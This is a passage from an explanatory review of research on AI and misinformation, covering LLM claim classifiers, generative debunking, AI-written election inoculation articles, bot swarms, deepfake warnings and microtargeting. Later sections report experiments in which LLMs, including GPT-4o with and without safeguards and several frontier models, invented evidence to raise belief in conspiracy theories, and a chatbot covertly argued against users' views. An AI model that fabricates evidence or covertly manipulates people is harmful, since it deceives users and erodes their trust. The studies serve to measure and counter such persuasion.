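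*ClimateCheck 2026* (Abu Ahmad, Upravitelev and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which Ehrhart and colleagues took the same approach. They gave GPT-5.2 detailed definitions of the CARDS categories and asked it to classify short claims, mostly from social media. Its F1 was 0.583 when every category counted equally, the third-best result in the competition. When common categories counted for more, its F1 was 0.844, largely because most of the claims contained no misinformation and it recognised those well. Neither score is comparable with the fallacy detector's 0.73, because the competition used different texts and many more categories, and some claims had two correct labels.

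On the training data, GPT-5.2 missed climate denial about twice as often as it wrongly flagged a claim. A platform that wants to avoid false accusations might prefer this kind of error, but missed claims can also do harm through the implied truth effect.

People also found the categories difficult. All four of the competition's human labellers agreed on about two-thirds of the claims. Their agreement met the usual standard for this kind of research on the five main claims, but fell just short of it on the detailed categories. For example, GPT-5.2 treated a headline saying that warming may be less severe than models predicted as a claim about how sensitive the climate is, whereas the official label was an attack on the reliability of the science. A reasonable reader could choose either. Fallacies pose similar problems, and *Beyond Logical Forms* (Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino, 2026)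 still describes their more nuanced forms as an obstacle to automatic classification.

None of this establishes whether a claim is true. CARDS is useful because contrarians often repeat the arguments it recognises, but a new falsehood may fit none of its categories. The competition's other task was closer to the fact-checking that the 2017 paper proposed. Software had to search 394,269 scientific abstracts for those relevant to a claim and decide whether each one supported or refuted it. In the best entry, by Ehrhart and colleagues, the top five results contained 44% of the abstracts that people had marked as relevant, and the F1 score for the verdicts was 0.74. Abu Ahmad and colleagues also found that some kinds of climate disinformation are harder to verify than others. One would expect this, because scientists publish measurements of sea level but don't study claims such as that environmentalism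 is a religion.

### Writing the correction

In *Generative Debunking of Climate Misinformation* (2024), Zanartu, Otmakhova and colleagues, again including Cook, added the last part of the system, an LLM that writes corrections. They call this method generative debunking. Each correction follows the order fact, myth, fallacy, fact, which the 2020 edition of the *Debunking Handbook* recommends.

The correction opens with a fact because it needs to offer an alternative explanation, one that explains at least as much as the myth does. If the myth is that the sun is causing global warming, the correction should name the real cause. It then states the myth once. Some researchers used to advise against this because they feared a backfire effect, but a single reminder seems to help people update their beliefs. Repeating the myth more often is risky because familiar statements seem truer.

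The third layer explains the fallacy, partly because a fact and a myth can cancel each other out. In one experiment on Instagram posts, explaining the misleading technique worked whether people saw the explanation before or after the myth, but a factual correction failed if the myth came afterwards. Explaining the technique can also help people recognise the same fallacy in other subjects and counter statements that are true but misleading. Finally, the correction repeats the fact. People remember best what they read first and last, and repetition makes a true statement more believable too.

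In Zanartu and colleagues' example, the software receives a sentence calling carbon dioxide part of plants' "daily bread". The correction starts with the fact that although more carbon dioxide can help plants grow, it also helps invasive species spread, worsens plant diseases and warms the climate. The myth layer then restates the claim that plants need carbon dioxide and thrive on more of it, as they do in some greenhouses. The next layer identifies the fallacy as oversimplification, because greenhouse results leave out the heat stress, drought and extreme weather that come with climate change. The correction ends with a shorter version of the opening fact.

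This is a decent correction, but the input sentence did not mention greenhouses. The LLM added an argument for the myth and then rebutted it, so some readers will first encounter that argument in the correction. The example is also an easy one. Zanartu and colleagues noticed that the stronger models did well on widespread myths like this but sometimes made mistakes on rarer ones, such as the claim that hurricane-related flooding in the US shows no trend.

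### Rating the corrections

Zanartu and colleagues tried three combinations of model and prompt. GPT-4 received one long prompt with the list of fallacies and a fixed example. Google's PaLM 2 also received a single prompt, which included the fallacy detector's output and an expert's correction of a similar myth. Mixtral, an openly available model, had a separate prompt for each layer. It searched the web for the first fact and used the detector's output to explain the fallacy. For the last layer, CARDS labelled the claim, and the software used that label to find evidence in a database of refuted climate claims.

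Each combination corrected the same 20 myths, for a total of 60 corrections. Four of the paper's authors, one of them an expert in climate misinformation, rated the corrections without knowing which model had written them. They scored each fact and each explanation of a fallacy as 1 (major flaws), 2 (minor flaws) or 3 (excellent). They did not score the restated myth, so their ratings don't measure how often an LLM strengthened it. The table gives the mean scores, with the two facts averaged.

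| Model and prompt | Facts, non-experts | Facts, expert | Fallacy, non-experts | Fallacy, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one general prompt | 2.33 | 2.13 | 2.47 | 2.35 |
| PaLM 2, one prompt with added material | 1.95 | 1.78 | 2.15 | 2.35 |
| Mixtral, four prompts with added material | 2.41 | 1.75 | 2.60 | 2.40 |

All 60 corrections had the right structure, but the facts were their weak point, and the raters often disagreed about them. Two non-experts gave the opening fact the same score between 38% and 55% of the time, depending on the model. Choosing among the three scores at random would produce about 33% agreement. The non-experts agreed more often about the fallacies, perhaps because they had a list of definitions.

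The non-experts were more lenient than the expert on everything except PaLM 2's explanations of fallacies. They ranked Mixtral's facts first and the expert ranked them last, by a small margin. Mixtral's facts tended to be specific, which the non-experts seem to have found convincing. One myth was that the climate has too many interacting variables for anyone to model reliably. Mixtral's answer, which cited NASA, was that carbon dioxide traps heat and raises temperatures. This is true but doesn't address the objection. The non-experts gave this answer the highest score and the expert gave it the lowest.

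The experiment was small, and because the model and the prompt changed together, it can't show which mattered more. Zanartu and colleagues considered the system unfit for wide use. Current LLMs would probably get more of the facts right, but most people who read corrections aren't experts, and they would have as much trouble as these raters noticing that a plausible answer addresses the wrong question. Good ratings also don't show that a correction changes readers' beliefs, because the raters judged the text and nobody measured its effect on readers.

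### What readers believed afterwards

The closest evidence for climate myths comes from corrections that people wrote. Skeptical Science has published about 250 rebuttals since Cook founded it in 2007. In *Quantifying the impact of Skeptical Science rebuttals in reducing climate misperceptions*, Cook, Winkler and colleagues (2026) surveyed visitors who reached a rebuttal through a Google search. Before reading, each visitor rated their agreement with either a relevant fact or a myth, chosen at random. Those who scrolled to the end rated the same statement again. Of the roughly 858,000 people who saw the survey invitation between November 2021 and July 2025, 6,261 answered both times.

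Agreement with both the myths and the facts fell by small but statistically significant amounts. Overall accuracy barely changed (p = 0.49, so chance alone would often produce a difference this large). Cook and colleagues write that discernment improved, since belief in myths fell by more than belief in facts, but their own test does not support that conclusion.

They were encouraged that the visitors with the least accurate beliefs improved most. About 7% of those who started on the wrong side of the scale ended on the right side. But the study had no control group, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a more moderate one when asked again, whatever they read in between. Visitors who started at either end of the scale, including the 46% at the top, could also move only toward the middle. These effects could explain much of the pattern, and perhaps some of the lost belief in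 facts.

Many visitors also read very little. Half spent a minute or less between the two questions.

Cook and colleagues examined the three best and three worst rebuttals to find out why some did better than others. They concluded that the best ones stated a clear replacement fact, which fits the advice to offer an alternative explanation. Two of the worst addressed the myth that carbon dioxide was higher in the distant past without overheating the planet, and neither clearly explained that the sun was cooler then. The evidence gives less support to the fallacy layer, since by their description the only one of the six that explicitly explained the fallacy was among the worst. Six rebuttals are too few to settle either point, and Cook and colleagues recommend testing the layers separately in controlled experiments.

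### AI-written articles about election rumours

A randomised experiment on election rumours gives a clearer result for text written by an LLM. In *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024) tested 4,293 registered US voters in August 2024. Participants read the AI-written article before they saw the rumour, so the experiment tested inoculation against a particular claim rather than debunking. The method fits the description of technocognition, although the researchers do not call it that. The team, mainly from Caltech and Washington University in St. Louis, published the final version in 2026.

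The team gave Anthropic's LLM Claude 3.5 Sonnet an article promoting a rumour, along with a set of facts from the US government's cybersecurity agency. They kept revising the prompt for a rumour about voter fraud until the result needed no more editing. They then used that prompt for four other rumours, including ones about hacking and voting machines. Some participants read the resulting article, and a control group read one about remote work. Everyone then read a shortened Breitbart article promoting the rumour.

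In the control group, average belief in the rumour rose from 4.89 to 5.32 on a scale from 0 to 10. Among people who had read the AI-written article first, it fell from 4.85 to 4.78. The article made a difference of about half a point, mostly by preventing the increase rather than by changing the minds of people who already believed the rumour. The effect was smaller but still significant a week later, and was similar among Republicans, Democrats and independents. Linegar and colleagues also report that participants became more confident in true statements about elections, whereas agreement with facts fell among Skeptical Science's visitors.

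The articles had less effect on trust in the election itself. Confidence that votes across the country would be counted accurately fell in both groups after they read Breitbart, but it fell by about 0.2 points less in the group given the AI-written article. That benefit had disappeared a week later. Caltech's *Using AI to Thwart Election Misinformation* wrongly reports that it was still measurable then, when only the effect on belief in the rumours was.

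Savat (2026), in *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds*, reports that articles written by AI alone were no less effective than those that humans also reviewed. The evidence for this is weaker than for the main result, because the team had not planned the comparison in advance and humans had reviewed only the voter-fraud article. The comparison is therefore between different rumours, some more persuasive than others. The experiment also can't show whether an expert would have written a more effective article, since no participant read one by a human author.

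The experiment supports a method that takes less work for experts, who refine one prompt that the LLM then uses to draft an article for each new rumour. The abstract of the published version, reprinted in WashU's *Betsy Sinclair Publishes New Article on AI and Misinformation*, limits this conclusion to elections and leaves health and climate for later work. The experiment also did not test distribution, because the survey showed participants the article, whereas a real campaign would have to spot a rumour early and reach voters before the rumour did.

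## Protection against bots and AI-generated falsehood

In their 2017 paper, Lewandowsky and colleagues warned that a few operatives could make an opinion look widespread by using bots (accounts run by software) and sock puppets (fake personas). They cited an estimate that automated pro-Trump traffic on Twitter in 2016 was at least four times as common as automated pro-Clinton traffic, and thought this traffic might have made Trump look more popular than he was.

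### How fake support protects a false belief

People tend to overestimate how many others share their opinion, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. For example, the few respondents in the Australian surveys who denied climate change thought that nearly half the population agreed with them. People who overestimate their support are harder to persuade and less willing to compromise, partly because they treat agreement as evidence and see a correction as the view of a few dissenters. Agreement does make a conclusion more likely to be right when many people have reached it independently, but not when one operator has written all the comments supporting it.

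The surveys measured an ordinary misjudgement and did not involve bots, so they show how large the gap can be but not whether fake accounts widen it.

Older bots were fairly easy to catch because they posted the same message at the same time. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, describe how generative AI could remove this weakness. In a "swarm", each AI-controlled persona has its own memory and writing style and adapts to the replies it gets, but they all pursue the same goal. Personas in different communities could appear to agree independently, which Schroeder and colleagues call "synthetic consensus".

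Much of this is projection. In the best-known precedent, Russia's 2016 Twitter operation, which people ran by hand, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines Mali and Ethiopia, describes the full capabilities of swarms as still emerging.

Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to monitor traffic continuously for coordination that is unlikely to be accidental, and to submit to public audits. They also propose an optional "AI shield" that would label posts likely to come from a swarm and let users hide them. These proposals fit technocognition. They also avoid the dispute over who decides what is true, because the software looks for accounts that falsely appear independent rather than for false claims. But real grassroots campaigns also come in sudden bursts, so the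 software could flag citizens as bots. Platforms also have a reason to ignore fake accounts, which inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue.

### Warnings on deepfakes

A deepfake is a video, image or recording in which AI makes someone appear to say or do something they did not. The European Union's AI Act requires those who publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested whether such disclosure is enough.

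In their first two experiments, with 175 and 275 Americans, participants watched a one-minute video in which a fictional local official, John Carter, seemed to admit in a bar that he had taken a bribe. Some first read a warning that this video had been flagged as a deepfake. In the second experiment, others read only that deepfakes exist. A control group watched a version in which noise from a slot machine drowned out the confession. The third experiment, with 223 people in Britain, used an AI-generated video of a fictional vegan influencer confessing that she had been seen eating meat.

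Participants said whether the person was guilty and explained why. The table gives the share who judged the person guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| Experiment | Confession inaudible | Deepfake, no warning | Deepfake, general warning | Deepfake, specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (official) | 12.0% | not tested | not tested | 53.3% |
| 2 (official) | 10.4% | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
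| 3 (influencer) | not tested | 87.5% | not tested | 56.0% |

The specific warning considerably reduced reliance on the video, but about half of those who read it still relied on the video, including many who had accepted the warning. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 warned participants said the video was a deepfake, and 28 of those 52 still used it to conclude that Carter was guilty. This closely resembles the continued-influence effect, except that the warning came before the false information.

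Warnings also affected how viewers responded to real footage. The general warning did not make people more likely to call a video fake, but it lowered their belief in Carter's guilt even when an actor had really spoken the words. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general warnings because they could make people cynical about whether any video is authentic. When the specific warning was wrongly attached to the real video, viewers leaned towards thinking it was fake. A politician caught on a genuine recording could exploit this by calling it a deepfake.

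The main weakness of the experiments is that Carter and his story were made up, so some participants may have treated the confession in the fake video as part of the plot. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out, although no participant's written explanation suggested it. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports a similar result from another study, in which deepfakes reduced support for politicians and fact-checks did not fully restore it.

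Political falsehoods may be effective even without video. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) describes an experiment in which 443 people encountered invented political scandals as homemade deepfakes, synthetic audio or text. The deepfakes planted false memories and in some cases cut voting intentions by up to 20%, but they were not consistently more effective than plain text.

Clark and Lewandowsky conclude that regulators should consider removing or prohibiting deepfakes. This goes further than the 2017 paper, in which Lewandowsky and his co-authors ruled out censorship. The difference is defensible because a fabricated confession is not an opinion, but a ban would have to exempt satire, which uses the same technology.

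A label that only identifies AI as the author does even less. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey experiment with more than 1,500 Americans. Most participants believed the labels, but the labels made no difference to how persuasive the policy messages were. This response may be reasonable, since an argument for paying student athletes is no weaker because software wrote it. *Industrialized Deception* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) points out that technical records of a file's origin can prove who signed the file but not that its content is true.

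### Messages tailored to the reader

The 2017 paper also mentioned Cambridge Analytica, a company that claimed to target voters according to their psychology. Such microtargeting used to require someone to write and test each version of an advertisement. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) tested whether an LLM could do this.

They used one personality trait, openness to experience, which is roughly a liking for the new over the familiar. In two studies, with 440 and 804 people in Britain, participants rated how persuasive they found ten real political advertisements from Facebook. Software had scored the openness of each advertisement's text, and a questionnaire measured the openness of each person. The researchers then calculated the mismatch:

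mismatch = |z(person's openness) − z(advertisement's openness)|

Here z is the number of standard deviations a score lies above or below the average. The larger the mismatch, the less persuasive people found the advertisement. In two further studies, with about 800 people each, LLMs rewrote the advertisements for people with high or low openness. The effect narrowly missed statistical significance with GPT-3. With ChatGPT it was significant, but less than half as large as with the real advertisements.

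Simchon and colleagues simulated such an effect in a large audience. Going from a typical mismatch to a perfect match would lead another 2,490 people in every 100,000 to rate an advertisement above the midpoint of the scale. They note that many elections are decided by smaller margins, but the simulation did not estimate how people would vote.

In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) added a popup warning to some of the advertisements that matched participants' personalities. Later versions of the popup said that the advertisement's style seemed tailored to appeal to them. Across three studies with 1,767 participants in total, the popup had no meaningful effect on how persuasive people found the advertisements. The studies were large enough that they would probably have detected even a 5% reduction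 in persuasiveness.

Other researchers have found no advantage in tailoring messages to individual readers. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 personal data about each reader, and the tailored messages were no more persuasive than generic ones. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) reports that AI-written messages shifted readers' views by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, with no demonstrable gain from tailoring. Simchon and colleagues measured how persuasive an advertisement seemed, so people may like a tailored message better without changing their minds any further.

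Current LLMs seem to persuade mainly by providing a lot of information. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found in experiments with 19,145 people that LLMs were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. After coaching, the experts could match an AI only when the researchers restricted it to human speed and message length.

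In all these experiments, the researchers presented the message to people directly. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead tested a chatbot that covertly argued against users' views of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to use this chatbot, an ordinary chatbot, or an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

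Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political debate. But the result covers only one policy, and a covert chatbot might be more persuasive on subjects people raise more often, such as their health.

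Some warnings do work during a conversation. In an experiment described in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a chatbot tried to move people towards a negative belief, and some of them had an interface that pointed out the chatbot's manipulative tactics as it used them. Beliefs moved 3.3 points on a 100-point scale among people with the interface, compared with 15.3 points among those without it. Carrella and colleagues' popup warned readers that someone had probably targeted them, whereas this interface identified the tactic. That may explain the difference in results, since inoculation also relies on explaining tactics, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

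### Changing the model's instructions

A countermeasure can also act on the LLM before it writes anything. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and discussed it with an LLM instructed to argue for or against it.

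The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the LLM argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Participants thought the LLM promoting the theory gave stronger arguments and more new information. The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o, and its safeguards made little difference. One participant was 49% confident that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. That confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, then dropped to 10% after a second conversation corrected the false claims.

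Such reversals were typical. In the first experiment, the correction left people believing the theory less than they had at the start. However, they received it immediately, and someone misled by a chatbot at home would probably not receive a correction at all.

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When promoting a theory, it raised belief by 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 in the second experiment, but it still reduced belief about as well as before. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it did not try and often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Even when it did promote the theory, it was less persuasive than before. The remaining effect came largely from true statements that it selected or arranged to mislead, which a fact-checker who examined each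 statement separately would miss.

The fourth experiment gave four leading models of the time no instruction to be truthful and explicitly allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote them or argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build this restraint into a capable model, but most had not done so at the time.

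The truth instruction tested by Costello and colleagues fits the description of technocognition, though they don't use the term. Information architecture includes the rules that determine what people see, and a chatbot's instructions are such rules. The truth instruction draws on the psychological finding that people respond to a large number of apparent facts and can't check them mid-conversation. Unlike friction, which is meant to make users more careful, it improves the information they receive and leaves them free to ask about anything. It doesn't protect users from an operator who wants to deceive them, because the operator writes the instructions. Costello and colleagues present it as a proof of concept, not as a defence against determined misuse.

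### Technocognition and generative AI

Smekalin's chapter *Integrating information behaviour and technocognition* combines the 2017 idea of technocognition with the study of how people seek and use information, as a method for approaching AI-driven misinformation. It appears in *The end of reality as we knew it*, a book on disinformation and fact-checking.

In *The seven roles of generative AI*, Nygren, Spearing and colleagues, including Ecker (2026), consider how generative AI could combat misinformation as an informer, guardian, persuader, integrator, collaborator, teacher and playmaker. They list hallucinations (false statements that an LLM presents as fact), the reinforcement of bias, and manipulation as risks. The experiments support two of these concerns. Factual errors were the main weakness of generative debunking, and in Costello and colleagues' experiments the same LLM could argue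 persuasively for either side. Nygren and colleagues call for regulation, transparency, human oversight and AI literacy. Clark and Lewandowsky's results suggest that transparency alone will not be enough, at least for deepfakes.

### Are the fears overblown?

One objection is that AI will make little difference to the spread of misinformation because demand, not supply, limits it. People who want false stories can already find more than they have time to read, and everyone else ignores them, so most of the additional stories AI produces would go unread. Altay and Mercier similarly argue that mistrust creates the demand for false claims.

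Much of the evidence supports this. The Russian posts of 2016 mostly reached a small group, and the covert chatbot barely changed its users' views. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that LLMs out-persuade experts in studies but finds no evidence that they do so outside them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that turning this ability into real influence may be harder. Costello and colleagues also found that people were reluctant to pass on what an LLM had persuaded them of. In their last experiment, none of the four models significantly increased the share of participants willing to post in favour of the theory, but models arguing against it cut that share by about 24 percentage points.

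The fact-checking charity Full Fact and the University of Westminster studied 112 AI-made falsehoods for Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*. People in Britain saw these items tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. The researchers judged that 41% had substantive potential to cause harm and that 59% had little or none. The sample was not exhaustive, and views don't show that anyone believed what they saw.

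The objection is weaker on what happens after people encounter a falsehood. In Costello and colleagues' study, the LLM shifted the views of undecided participants. Most of the viewers warned in Clark and Lewandowsky's study knew the video was fake, but many of them still relied on it. If people judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, a convincing swarm of bots could also create some of the demand for the falsehoods it spreads. Nobody has yet shown this happening on a real platform.

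The argument about supply and demand also fits chatbots less well than social media. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rumour already wants information about it, and the answer depends on the model's training and instructions. That answer usually doesn't compete with other content for the reader's attention the way a false post in a feed does.
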